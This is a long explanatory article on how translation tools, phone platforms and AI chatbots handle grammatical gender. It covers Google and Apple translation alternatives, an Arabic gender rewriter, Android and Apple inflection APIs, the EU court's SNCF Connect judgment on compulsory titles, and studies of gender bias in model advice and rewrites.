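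The models that wrote the texts in these studies are all well over a year old, so current ones may do better. The kind of text also favoured neutral wording. As *GFG – Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) points out, people accept such wording most readily in institutional writing like that of the European Parliament. For example, *la cittadinanza* ("the citizenry") fits a parliamentary speech better than a chat about a broken washing machine.

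### Unnatural, political or just unfamiliar?

When an assistant doesn't know the user's gender, neutral wording can't get it wrong. It also suits people who are neither men nor women, for whom standard Polish and Hebrew have no separate form. In the Microsoft survey, Welsh, Norwegian and Vietnamese participants described neutral constructions as simple, and Greek and Ukrainian participants reported that people increasingly prefer them to masculine-only wording.

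Sitaram and colleagues also argue that unfamiliar forms can become normal. The Swedish neutral pronoun *hen* was proposed in 1966, a major newspaper banned it in 2012, and the Swedish Academy's dictionary included it by 2014. One of their English-speaking participants reported needing about half a book to get used to singular "they". But *hen* and "they" are single words. A Hebrew speaker would have to get used to new forms of verbs, adjectives and "you" all at once, so the Swedish example doesn't show that the Hebrew dot will become normal.

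Opponents of neutral forms raise two objections that are easy to confuse: that the forms are hard to read or ungrammatical, and that they take a political side. An Arabic participant felt caught between the two, since a sentence could be politically correct but ungrammatical, or the reverse. There is some disagreement about readability, even for the asterisk. In *Episode 12. Kann Sprache gleichzeitig korrekt, barrierefrei und gendergerecht sein?*, a podcast with Lobin as guest, Großmann and Oktar (2026) conclude, partly from a University of Graz study, that gender-fair German can be both correct and accessible.

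Both objections are strong against marks and invented words, but much weaker against rewording. Few Spanish speakers would see a political statement in *Te damos la bienvenida* ("We welcome you"), although it avoids the choice between *bienvenido* and *bienvenida* as completely as an invented ending would. Rewording one Hebrew sentence with an infinitive is unremarkable, but an assistant that used only infinitives for an hour would sound bureaucratic. None of these studies measured how users felt about a long neutral conversation.

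The masculine is political too, since some users will read it as a deliberate choice. Microsoft's German rule of using the asterisk only after the user has done so is sensible, because a person who writes *Kolleg\*innen* is unlikely to object to seeing it back. When a first message such as "How do I reset my password?" gives the assistant nothing to copy, it can usually find ordinary wording that neither supporters nor opponents of the asterisk would notice.

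## Offering both versions in Google Translate, Apple Translate and an Arabic rewriter

A translation has to stay close to what the user wrote, so a translator can't always avoid gender by rewording. Google Translate and Apple's Translate app sometimes offer more than one version instead and let the user choose. This is simple for "I am tired", where only the speaker's gender is missing, but harder for a sentence that mentions two or three people.

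### Google Translate

Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced the feature in December 2018. Until then, Google Translate had given one translation even when both a feminine and a masculine form were possible. It now began to show both for single English words in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how the Turkish version worked:

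1. A classifier decided whether the sentence left a person's gender open. Google trained it on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated. A list of pronouns would not have been enough, because Turkish often omits them. *Biliyor mu?* can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?", and it contains no word for either.
2. If the gender was open, the system translated the sentence three times. A tag at the start of the sentence requested a feminine translation the first time and a masculine one the second time. The third request had no tag and produced the default translation.
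3. The system compared the results and showed the pair only if the two versions were identical apart from gender. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw only the default.

Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way. The model followed the tags 99% of the time, but because the comparison in the third step was strict, only about 60% of eligible queries produced a pair.

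Google was strict because a pair of translations that described a man more formally than a woman would introduce a new bias while correcting the old one. But two translations produced separately often differ by chance, and Google needed a new classifier, with new training data, for every source language. In April 2020, Google extended the method to English-to-Spanish translation and replaced it for translation into English.

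*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) explains the replacement, which starts with one ordinary translation. If a neutral phrase in the source has become "he" or "she", a second model rewrites the English sentence in the other gender. A final step still checks that nothing else has changed, but the two versions are much more likely to pass when one is a rewrite of the other.

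To train the rewriter, Google used a program to swap the pronouns in ordinary English sentences. When a pronoun had two possible replacements, a language model chose the more natural sentence. For example, "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car".

Google measured the improvement as a relative reduction in bias, where a translation counts as biased if it makes a choice of gender that the source doesn't specify:

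Bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

A fall from 90% to 45% would therefore be a 50% reduction. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the first method to 95% with the second, and it was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When the system showed a pair, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

These results depend partly on English being an easy target language. Changing "he" to "she" rarely affects the rest of an English sentence, but a Spanish rewriter would also have to change articles, nouns and adjectives.

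The product still works much the same way for users. According to Google's help page as of June 2026, two labelled versions appear under the message "Translations are gender-specific". They are listed alphabetically by label, so "feminine" comes first in English. The feature covers single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. Sometimes the user gets only one version, with a notice that gender-specific translations are limited, so the user at least knows that another version may be correct.

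In February 2026, Google also introduced alternative translations written by Gemini, its language model, and an "ask" button for follow-up questions (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*). The announcement covers idioms and tone, not gender, although a user could presumably ask about gender too.

The 2018 launch did not cover first-person sentences. Slator, a trade publication, reported examples from the researcher Eva Vanmassenhove, who later co-wrote the ConGA study. In French and Spanish, "I am a nurse" came out feminine and "I am a surgeon" masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" was masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" was feminine.

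A pair of translations can also leave it unclear whose gender differs. The maker of Fairslator, a competing tool, argues that Google's system can detect that something in a sentence is feminine or masculine without identifying who it refers to. This hardly matters for "I am tired", but with "I am tired and you are late", a user who doesn't read the target language can't tell whether the label "feminine" describes the sender, the recipient or both.

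### Apple Translate and the number of combinations

Two translations are enough when one person's gender is unspecified. Two such people require four, because each person's gender can vary independently, and *n* people require 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

| English sentence | People of unspecified gender | Versions | Choices for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse called | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The doctor met the nurse | 2 | 4 | 2 |
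| The doctor met the nurse and the patient | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Eight translations would be tedious to read, but three choices are manageable. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, a paper mainly from Apple, therefore have the model write one translation that contains both forms wherever gender matters. "The secretary was angry with the boss" becomes:

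(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Choosing from each of the three brackets independently would give eight sentences, four of them ungrammatical, such as one with a masculine *secretario* and a feminine *enojada* ("angry"). The first two brackets both describe the secretary, so they have to change together. The model also records which English word controls each bracket. If the user makes the secretary a woman, the software changes *el secretario* and *enojado* to their feminine forms and leaves the word for the boss unchanged.

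To record these links, Garg and colleagues used one of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They trained it to focus on the right English word whenever the model writes a bracket. During training, the model tries to minimise this quantity:

*L* = *L*<sub>translation</sub> − (*λ*/*k*) Σ log *P*<sub>*i*</sub>

*L*<sub>translation</sub> is the usual penalty for a poor translation, *k* is the number of brackets, and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the head's attention that goes to the correct English word for bracket *i*. If all the attention goes to the right words, every *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 and the second term is zero. That term grows as attention goes to other words, and *λ* sets its weight.

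Ordinary collections of translations don't contain brackets, so the team added them automatically before training. Their software found people in the English whose gender was ambiguous, produced an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of the existing translation, merged the two and linked each difference to a person. The finished model produces every version in a single pass, without the delay of a separate classifier or rewriter.

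The model also has to recognise when the sentence already indicates a person's gender. In "The lawyer fought to keep his child, who is a gangster, safe from the judge", "his" shows that the lawyer is a man, so the translation should offer choices only for the child and the judge. If the child is a daughter, the Spanish *hijo* ("child") becomes *hija*, and *un* becomes *una* before *gángster*.

The table shows how well the finished models did. The last column gives the difference in translation quality between the masculine and feminine versions, measured in BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

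| From English into | Offers of a choice that were justified | Ambiguous sentences that got a choice | Brackets that matched the reference | Masculine–feminine quality gap, ordinary model → new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87% | 88% | 48% | 8.6 → 0.8 |
| Spanish | 94% | 92% | 62% | 10.4 → 1.0 |
| French | 87% | 87% | 59% | 8.1 → 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 92% | 94% | 60% | 12.5 → 1.1 |
| Russian | 81% | 77% | 38% | 5.3 → 1.5 |
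| Italian | 94% | 89% | 53% | 11.6 → 3.2 |

The models were good at identifying when to offer a choice. The figures for matching brackets look poor, but a correct translation probably counts as a failure if it uses a different noun from the reference. When the software only had to add brackets to an existing translation, 79–88% of the brackets matched. General translation quality stayed the same or fell by less than one BLEU point.

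Apple released the feature with iOS 17 in 2023 for translation from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese, according to its *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*. The French-speaking reviewer in MacStories' *Is Apple’s Translate App Still Getting Lost in Translation?* (2023) liked that the app highlights gendered words and opens a menu when the user taps one. The reviewer had rarely seen this elsewhere and found that other apps' guesses failed when a sentence gave no context.

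Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 26 describes the same design, with light-coloured words to tap and a setting to turn the option off. It also says translations default to a gender-neutral form when gender is unspecified. That can't be true of every word, because Spanish has only *enfermero* and *enfermera* for "nurse", so one of them has to appear first. The equivalent page for iOS 27 doesn't mention the gender option, but this doesn't establish that Apple has removed it.

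### An Arabic rewriter with separate settings for "I" and "you"

Apple's method can handle any number of people in a sentence. In a conversation, a system usually needs to handle only two, the speaker and the listener. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) describes a system built for that case. The user enters an Arabic sentence and specifies each person's gender, and the system rewrites the words that don't match.

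A companion paper, *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (Alhafni, Obeid and Habash, 2022), uses the example "I am a doctor and you are a nurse". Google Translate made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, one of four possible versions.

| Speaker | Listener | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | *ana tabib wa-anta mumarrid* |
| Woman | Man | *ana tabiba wa-anta mumarrid* |
| Man | Woman | *ana tabib wa-anti mumarrida* |
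| Woman | Woman | *ana tabiba wa-anti mumarrida* |

Showing only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version would leave out a woman doctor talking to a male nurse. If she starts from Google's version, which makes the doctor masculine and the nurse feminine, the rewriter has to change both job titles. It does this in three stages.

First, a language model labels each word with the person it refers to and that person's gender. *Tabib* is masculine and refers to the speaker, while *mumarrida* is feminine and refers to the listener. *Ana* ("I") is neutral. Written "you" is also neutral, because ordinary spelling omits the vowel that distinguishes *anta* from *anti*. When "your" is an ending on a noun, the model labels the noun and the ending separately.

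Next, the system replaces each word that conflicts with the requested genders. To find a replacement, it searches its training data for the same word after the same preceding word, and then for the word alone. If both searches fail, it uses a program that applies the rules of Arabic word formation. For words the program doesn't recognise, a small neural network spells out the new form letter by letter. Here the replacements are *tabiba* and *mumarrid*.

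The second stage ignores most of the sentence, so it can produce several candidates. In the third stage, a language model hides each word in turn, estimates how probable it is given all the others, and adds up the results:

Score = Σ log *P*(word *i* | all other words)

The candidate with the highest score becomes the output.

Some replacements change the whole word, not just its ending. In a sentence meaning "Dad, I am here", changing the listener to a woman turns *abi* ("Dad") into *ummi* ("Mum").

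On a test set of subtitles, the best version of the system achieved an F<sub>0.5</sub> score of 88.42 out of 100. Like the F1 score used for the inclusive Polish models, this combines precision and recall, but it gives more weight to precision:

F<sub>0.5</sub> = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision was 88.9% and recall was 86.7%. On a separate development set, 5.5% of the rewritten sentences contained an error, and two thirds of the errors came from the first stage. The error rate was 4.0% when both people were men and 7.2% when a man was addressing a woman.

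Alhafni and colleagues also used the system to correct Google Translate's Arabic output.

| Speaker / listener | Google Translate (BLEU) | After rewriting (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Man / man | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| Woman / man | 13.15 | 13.64 |
| Man / woman | 11.38 | 13.30 |
| Woman / woman | 10.96 | 13.23 |

The rewriter barely changed the result for two men, but it removed most of the disadvantage for two women. All the scores are low because Google's wording often differed from the subtitles, and the rewriter changes only gender.

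An assistant would need all four versions less often than the example suggests. For a competition in the same year, Alhafni and colleagues labelled 5,000 subtitle sentences whose English versions contained "I" or "you". In Arabic, 56% had no gendered words for the speaker or the listener, 37% had them only for the listener, and 5% had them only for the speaker. Just 1.4% had them for both, so two versions would have been enough for almost 99% of the sentences. A message several sentences long would more often need four. In Arabic, "you" also causes this problem much more often than "I", which matters for an assistant that addresses its user.

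### Telling the translator who is speaking

If the software already knows the speaker's and listener's genders, it can give them to the translation system. Moryossef and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding a phrase such as "She said to him:" before an English sentence, then removing the phrase from the translation. This works with a translation system that nobody can retrain, because the extra information is just more English.

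Alhafni and colleagues tried a similar idea, using a coded tag instead of the phrase. One of their simpler models scored 65.3 when it had to learn its own representation of the requested genders, and 79.1 when a tag at the start of the sentence specified them. The tag helped a great deal, but the system with three specialised stages still did better, scoring 88.1 on the same data.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest general-purpose language model in the three projects is GPT-3.5. Garg and colleagues tried using it to produce the all-masculine and all-feminine versions. With six examples in its prompt, it was about as good as a retrained translation model in most languages. In Russian, though, it produced alternatives for under 60% of the sentences that needed them, compared with 89% for the translation model.

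Current chatbots would very probably do better, and a user can write "I'm a woman writing to a man" in the request, but how they would score on the Arabic test is unknown. A chatbot that can write all four versions may also not offer them unprompted. The translation models that Rescigno and colleagues tested in 2026 still mostly used masculine forms for people whose gender was ambiguous.

### A text message or a twelve-step reply

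Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate "Are you ready? I'm tired" into Spanish for a text message. *¿Estás listo? Estoy cansado* is correct if the sender and recipient are both men. The assistant can then apply Apple's method in prose, with one choice for each person, by adding that *listo* becomes *lista* if the recipient is a woman and *cansado* becomes *cansada* if the sender is. It doesn't have to print the other three versions.

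Alternatives suit this situation well because the message is short, the user almost certainly knows both answers, and a mistake would reach someone else before the user could correct it. The explanation should refer to people ("if you are a woman"), because a user who doesn't know Spanish may not understand what "feminine" applies to.

Offering both versions works badly for long replies. If a Hebrew speaker asks how to repair a washing machine, the answer might contain twelve instructions, each with a gendered verb. All twelve address the same person, so the reply has only two correct versions, but printing both would double its length. Putting both forms of every verb side by side would make the user choose the same gender twelve times, and a voice assistant would have to read every form aloud.

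An app could link the twelve verbs to a single switch, as Apple links *secretario* to *enojado*. The companion paper on the Arabic rewriter proposes a similar control for websites, which would work like a choice of language. It reproduces a recipe for baba ghanoush that addresses the reader as a woman and an article on finding a job that addresses the reader as a man. But readers shouldn't have to set such a switch more than once, so it makes more sense as a stored preference than as part of every reply.

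The published evaluations of these systems measured only the translations, so they don't show how often users notice the second version, or whether those who do find it helpful or a nuisance.

None of the three systems offers a version for people who want neither the feminine nor the masculine. Johnson wrote in 2018 that Google planned to address non-binary gender, but the 2026 help page describes only two versions. Apple lists neutral forms and non-binary identities among the remaining challenges. Alhafni and colleagues also acknowledge the omission, and knew of no published sociolinguistic research on alternatives for Arabic.

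A third, neutral option would raise the number of combinations from 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 3<sup>*n*</sup>, or 27 for three people, but each menu in Apple's design would need only one more entry. Writing that entry is harder. A neutral version of the text message might be *¿Todo listo? Necesito descansar* ("All set? I need to rest"), which changes more than the endings. Google's check would reject this version because it filters out any pair that differs in more than gender.

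A language model can write such a sentence, but asking for it in the same instructions as the other two could make those two worse. When Jourdan and colleagues gave four models more detailed guidance on inclusive French, three translated the inclusive sentences better, but the masculine and feminine translations tended to get worse. Requesting the neutral version separately would avoid that problem.

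## Asking once through phone settings, and the French rail ticket judgment

If the user stated a preference once, the assistant could use it for all twelve gendered verbs in the Hebrew washing-machine instructions. Android and iOS have both offered app developers tools for applying such preferences since 2023.

But a company that asks for a preference is also collecting personal information. In January 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about a French company that required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" before they could buy a train ticket.

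### One French message on Android

The Grammatical Inflection API, the set of functions that Android 14 provides for this, doesn't change any words itself. The developer writes each version of a message in advance, and the phone picks one. For a user who prefers the feminine, the French subscription message from Android Developers reaches the screen like this:

1. The app asks which grammatical gender the user prefers, during setup or on a settings page. She chooses feminine.
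2. The app passes her answer to Android, which saves it for that app.
3. Android applies the new setting, which can mean rebuilding the screen.
4. The app requests the subscription message by name. Because the phone is set to French and the preference is feminine, Android looks in the app's file of feminine French messages.
5. Android finds "Vous êtes abonnée à..." and displays it. If that file had no such message, Android would take the version in the app's ordinary French file.

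| User's choice | File | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | values-fr-feminine | Vous êtes abonnée à... |
| Masculine | values-fr-masculine | Vous êtes abonné à... |
| Neuter, or no answer | values-fr (the default) | Abonnement à... activé |

In this example, someone who never answers the question gets neutral wording because the developer chose it. Android requires a default version of every message but doesn't check whether that version is gendered, so an app whose French has always been masculine will keep addressing users who haven't answered in the masculine until somebody rewrites the default.

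The API has separate values for a user who prefers the neuter and one who hasn't specified anything, according to the Android Developers reference pages. Both users see the same subscription message here, but an assistant would have good reason to treat them differently, because the first has asked for neutral wording, while the second might prefer the feminine and never have seen the question.

Developers can add these files for any language with grammatical gender, so coverage depends on how much each developer is willing to write and translate. The API only helps with messages to the person using the app, so developers need a different tool when a message mentions somebody else.

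### Apple's version changes the word

On Apple devices, the developer can write one sentence and mark the word that has to agree with the user's gender. *Unlock the power of grammatical agreement*, WWDC Notes' summary of a talk at Apple's 2023 developer conference, gives the Spanish greeting *Bienvenido a tu iPhone* ("Welcome to your iPhone"). If the developer marks *Bienvenido*, the software can change it to *Bienvenida*. For the French message, the developer would mark *abonné*. A user who prefers neutral wording would still need a different sentence, because neither *abonné* nor *abonnée* is neutral.

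The software gets the gender from a "term of address". Apple's developer page *TermOfAddress* lists masculine, feminine and neutral terms, and shows how the masculine one turns "They liked your post" into "He liked your post". According to Apple's reference page *feminine*, the feminine term also makes verbs and adjectives feminine when they refer to the person.

Developers can also define custom terms for a particular language. Apple's example is a set of English pronouns, *xey*, *xem*, *xeir*, *xeirs* and *xemself*, which produces "Xey liked your post". Because the definition contains only pronouns, it works well in English, where pronouns are nearly the only words that change, but it wouldn't supply a third ending for the French *abonné*.

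Apple warns that some terms of address don't exist in every language. In the sample code from Apple's talk *Unlock the power of grammatical agreement* (2023), an app stores a list of terms for each person and uses the first one that works in the language on screen. Someone could list *xey* first for English and the feminine second for French.

The summary of the talk lists Spanish, French and Italian as supported languages, and Slator's *Apple is Improving the Grammar in Multilingual Apps* reports that Apple added European Portuguese and German in 2023. Neither source mentions Hebrew, Arabic, Russian or Polish, whose verbs require the choice much more often. Apple may have added some of these since.

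Neither company's terms cover formality. A German user can't use them to choose between *du* and *Sie*.

### Who can read the answer

On Android, "asking once" usually means once per app, so a woman with ten French apps could have to answer the same question ten times. According to Android Developers' *GrammaticalInflectionManager*, Android saves each app's grammatical gender setting separately, keeps it when the app restarts, and includes it in backups if the user has turned them on.

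Android also has a system-wide value, which could solve this problem. A copy of Android's source code published by the e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, shows that the phone keeps this value in an encrypted file. But only "privileged preloaded applications" may read it, and other apps get an error if they try. Annemarie Apple's *Add READ_SYSTEM_GRAMMATICAL_GENDER to SystemUI*, a change to the same code, shows that Android's own interface has permission.

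PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, found a hidden "Terms of address" page in a test version of Android 14 and predicted that it would end repeated questions across all of a user's apps. Under the current permission rules, the page can't do that for apps that people install themselves, so users have to answer again in each one. The restriction sensibly protects privacy, since without it any game or shopping app could learn the user's gender without asking.

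Apple and Google each have a separate feature that lets people record their pronouns for others to see. Apple added a pronoun field to Contacts in iOS 17. 9to5Mac (2024) quotes Apple as saying that only supported Apple apps on the user's devices use these pronouns, and that neither Apple nor other developers receive them. People who exchange contact cards with the user do receive them. Google accounts have a similar field, where pronouns stay in the language the user entered them in. An app still could not determine from "they/them" in that field which Polish verb ending to use.

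### What a chatbot could use instead

None of these Android and Apple documents mentions an AI assistant. A preloaded assistant such as Gemini could in principle have permission to read Android's system-wide value, but it is unclear whether it does. A chatbot that the user installs from an app store would have to ask the user directly.

A chatbot app would also have to use the answer differently. Android and Apple designed their tools for sentences that a developer has written in advance, while a chatbot writes new ones. The app could store the preference in the usual way and add a line such as "Address the user in the feminine" to every prompt. This would be easy, but the preference would usually leave the phone, because most chatbots run on their makers' servers. In the subscription example, the phone can choose the right message without sending the app's maker anything.

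Chatbots such as ChatGPT already have a looser equivalent. Users can write custom instructions that apply across conversations, and the chatbot can remember facts from earlier ones. Both features accept ordinary language, so they can hold more than a phone setting. A user could write "I'm a woman. Use feminine forms in Hebrew and *du* in German", which covers both gender and formality across two languages.

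They are also less dependable. Once Android has a feminine setting and a feminine version of a message, it displays that version every time, whereas a language model can stop following an instruction. The translation models that Savoldi and colleagues tested often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then translated it in the masculine. It is unknown how often current chatbots make this kind of mistake with a stored preference, especially late in a long conversation. Memory adds another risk, because "I" may not refer to the user, as when she asks for help with her brother's cover letter.

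The larger problem may be that few people will think to write such an instruction. Someone whose chatbot keeps using the masculine may not realise that one sentence in the settings could change it. A setup question would reach many more people, but the company would have to decide whether users can skip it.

### "Monsieur" or "Madame" before buying a ticket

SNCF Connect sells French train tickets, season tickets and discount cards through its website and apps. Customers had to tick either "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy any of these. Mousse, a French LGBT rights association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. It was acting for 64 people, according to ILGA-Europe's *Joint statement welcoming CJEU judgment to halt unlawful gender title collection*. Mousse wanted the company to stop collecting titles or at least add an option such as "neutral" or "other".

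The CNIL closed the complaint in March 2021. It considered the title necessary for the contract with the customer, and addressing people by title normal in commercial, civil and administrative correspondence. Mousse appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

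The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. It also requires data minimisation, so the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the company needs for its stated purpose. *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 9 January in case C-394/23, covers two of the six grounds, necessity for a contract and legitimate interests. The French court had asked its question on the assumption that customers hadn't consented and that no law required the company to collect titles.

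#### Necessity for the contract

To rely on the contract, a company has to show that the data are objectively indispensable to the service. It isn't enough that the data are useful or that the terms and conditions mention them.

The judges agreed with SNCF Connect that a railway has to communicate with passengers, for example to send a ticket or announce a delay, and that politeness can be part of that. But they saw no need to adapt the message to the customer's gender. The company could use polite formulas that suit everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's English press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), calls these "generic, inclusive expressions".

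SNCF Connect seemed to be doing this already. Courthouse News reported that the court's advocate general, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, had pointed to its use of "Bonjour" and "Merci, bon voyage" ("Thank you, have a good journey"). The judges added that a customer who ticked the wrong title would apparently get the same journey.

At the hearing, SNCF Connect gave a second reason for collecting titles. Some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender, and staff may need to know a disabled passenger's gender to provide assistance. The judges replied that the company could ask those passengers and didn't need the title of everyone who travels by day.

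#### Legitimate interests

A company can also process data for a legitimate interest of its own, which may include marketing, if the data is strictly necessary for that interest and the customer's rights and freedoms do not outweigh it. The company must also tell customers what the interest is when it collects the data.

The judges left the final assessment to the French court but strongly indicated how it should rule. They reasoned that customers' names seemed enough to personalise a message. They also reasoned that people buying a train ticket wouldn't expect the company to process their gender identity, particularly for marketing alone, and that a risk of discrimination could outweigh the company's interest.

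SNCF Connect and the French government argued that the court should respect each country's social conventions, partly to protect linguistic diversity. The judges answered that this part of the GDPR doesn't mention conventions, and that in any case a company can follow them by using a polite form of address that doesn't depend on gender.

The CNIL had also pointed out that customers could object afterwards to the use of their title. The judges gave this no weight, because the right to object applies to processing that is already lawful and so can't help to make it lawful.

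### An optional question

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but doesn't decide the national case. The Conseil d'État did that in *Association Mousse* on 31 July 2025, when it annulled the CNIL's decision and sent the complaint back to be reconsidered. The judges acknowledged that many customers probably expect the company to address them by title, but the company could have met that expectation by making the question optional. They also found no evidence that leaving the title off a ticket would make a passenger harder to identify. SNCF Connect told them it had stopped collecting titles for some services and would stop completely by November 2025.

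The EU judgment covers only the compulsory question. Its reference to customers "who do not wish" to give a title suggests that the judges saw nothing wrong with letting other customers give one, but they didn't rule on optional questions or on consent. The French ruling is clearer about optional questions, although it binds only French authorities. A company that asks an optional question still needs a legal ground and has to explain what the answer is for.

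Android's example and a skippable question in a chatbot's setup seem to fit this reasoning well. Answering is optional, and users who don't answer get neutral wording and the same service. A chatbot that refused to start until the user chose "man" or "woman" would look much more like SNCF Connect's form.

### When "Bonjour" isn't enough

The judges' alternative is easy to use in a French greeting, but they didn't consider gender agreement in the rest of a message, or languages in which the polite "you" is itself gendered. A Polish railway that wants to ask "Did you catch your train?" would normally write *Czy zdążyła pani na pociąg?* to a woman and *Czy zdążył pan na pociąg?* to a man. It can avoid the choice with *Czy udało się zdążyć na pociąg?* (roughly, "Did catching the train work out?"). Like Hebrew infinitives, though, such wording doesn't suit a long conversation.

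This could matter legally, because under the court's test the less intrusive method has to achieve the purpose about as effectively. A company whose assistant holds long conversations in Polish could reasonably argue that neutral wording is less effective. That argument would be better than SNCF Connect's, but it wouldn't justify requiring an answer, since an optional question gives the assistant the right form for every user who cares to provide it.

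The judges also didn't discuss what a company may infer from the data it keeps. They suggested that SNCF Connect could personalise its messages with customers' names, but a first name such as Marie often reveals as much about gender as ticking "Madame".

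## Inferring gender from what the user writes

An Italian student who types *Sono indecisa* ("I'm undecided") has used a feminine ending, where a man would normally type *Sono indeciso*. An assistant can therefore write *se sei indecisa* ("if you're undecided") back to her with some confidence. It might also recommend different degree courses than it would to a man, which she hasn't asked it to do.

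### Five degree courses for an undecided student

Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested eleven commercial models for this in *Beyond Names*. In their prompts, a student asks for five Italian degree courses without mentioning any interests or grades. The prompts come in a masculine version (*studente*, *indeciso*), a feminine version (*studentessa*, *indecisa*), a version with neutral forms such as *student\**, and a baseline with no gendered words. The newest models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, date from mid-2025.

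Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answers to the masculine and feminine versions both began with computer engineering and economics. The man's list continued with medicine, communication science and biotechnology, and the woman's with nursing, language mediation and psychology.

To measure such differences, Benedetto and colleagues scored each list for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM):

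Score = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is 5 for the first course, 4 for the second, down to 1 for the last, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a STEM course and 0 for any other. Scores run from 0 to 15. If biotechnology counts as biology, the man's list scores 6 and the woman's 5. The Italian ministry doesn't classify medicine as STEM, so replacing medicine with nursing doesn't change the score, although many readers would find that the most revealing difference between the lists.

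They then compared groups using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

| Who the prompt is about | Masculine vs feminine | Masculine vs neutral | Feminine vs baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a student" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| "You are a student" | 2.62 | 0.55 | 2.36 |
| "My son / daughter" | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
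| All prompts | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Across all prompts, about 7% of the lists for feminine wording scored 0 or 1, meaning they had almost no STEM courses. Scores in the other groups rarely fell below 4. Feminine wording led to more courses in social science, history, philosophy and education. Masculine wording led to a narrower range of subjects, so men may miss some suggestions too.

Most of the overall difference comes from the "You are a student" prompts. These end by asking which courses "you" are considering, so the model plays the student. That matters to researchers who use models to simulate people, but users don't ask for advice that way. For a user writing about herself, the distance is 0.50. Swapping a STEM course with a non-STEM course just below it changes the score by one, so 0.50 is equivalent to making one such swap in half of the lists. This effect is small, but larger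 than the 0.20 between masculine and neutral wording.

The second measure, which is more revealing for these first-person prompts, reduces the positions of all 14 subject areas to a single axis on which engineering and the political and social sciences count most. Masculine wording was only 0.16 from the baseline but 1.05 from feminine wording, so a student who writes in the masculine gets much the same advice as one who doesn't reveal their gender. The neutral forms were closer to the feminine (0.22) than to the masculine (0.84), so typing an asterisk doesn't restore the baseline advice.

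Adding names such as Sofia and Leonardo increased the overall STEM distance from 1.20 to 1.73. The endings alone produced a difference 61–76% as large as the one found with names added, depending on the measure.

Benedetto and colleagues tried only one remedy, raising the models' temperature setting, which makes their choice of words more random. Raising it from 0 to 0.6 cut the STEM distances by 26% on average but hardly affected the subject measure. They didn't try telling the models to ignore gender. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the most consistent on the STEM score, but Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

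The student asked which courses to consider, not which ones women usually choose. That weakens the defense that the models' advice fits what she is likely to want because fewer women than men choose engineering. She also revealed her gender only because Italian grammar required a gendered ending, whereas an English speaker who types "I'm undecided" doesn't reveal their gender.

A better objection is that the prompts contain unusually little information. A real student might mention enjoying physics, which could easily outweigh a gendered word ending. Benedetto and colleagues leave this for future work and make no claim about whether human advisers would do better.

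### From a hunting trip to "himself"

English has no such endings, but a model can still add a gender when it rewrites a text. For *ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 short English texts, each about a person. The texts referred to the person by name, job, title or family relationship, and used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text as journalism and as humour.

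When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When the text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually following stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For jobs without a strong stereotype, the models used "he" more often than "she".

The models sometimes also guessed the writer's gender. One person described getting a warning for hunting in a national park, and GPT-4o rewrote this as a story about a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. In another rewrite, a barber's client had "his hair and beard trimmed", a more reasonable guess if the original mentioned the beard. A model also described Eli Thompson, who was cooking for "the husband", as a woman.

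Such unplanned errors, including some that had nothing to do with the writer, affected only 2.2% of the data. The study is also small, and Kotek reports that reviewers asked for more models and prompts. Still, the hunting example shows that an assistant can change a user's genderless "I" to "he" just because the task puts the story in the third person.

### Which gender goes with "I am emotional"?

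In many languages, even first-person sentences can require a guess about the user's gender. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski et al., 2025) tested which gender models attach to first-person statements in 30 European languages. It began with 3,565 English sentences, such as "I am emotional", linked to 16 stereotypes. In Slovak, a man would say *Som emotívny* and a woman would say *Som emotívna*.

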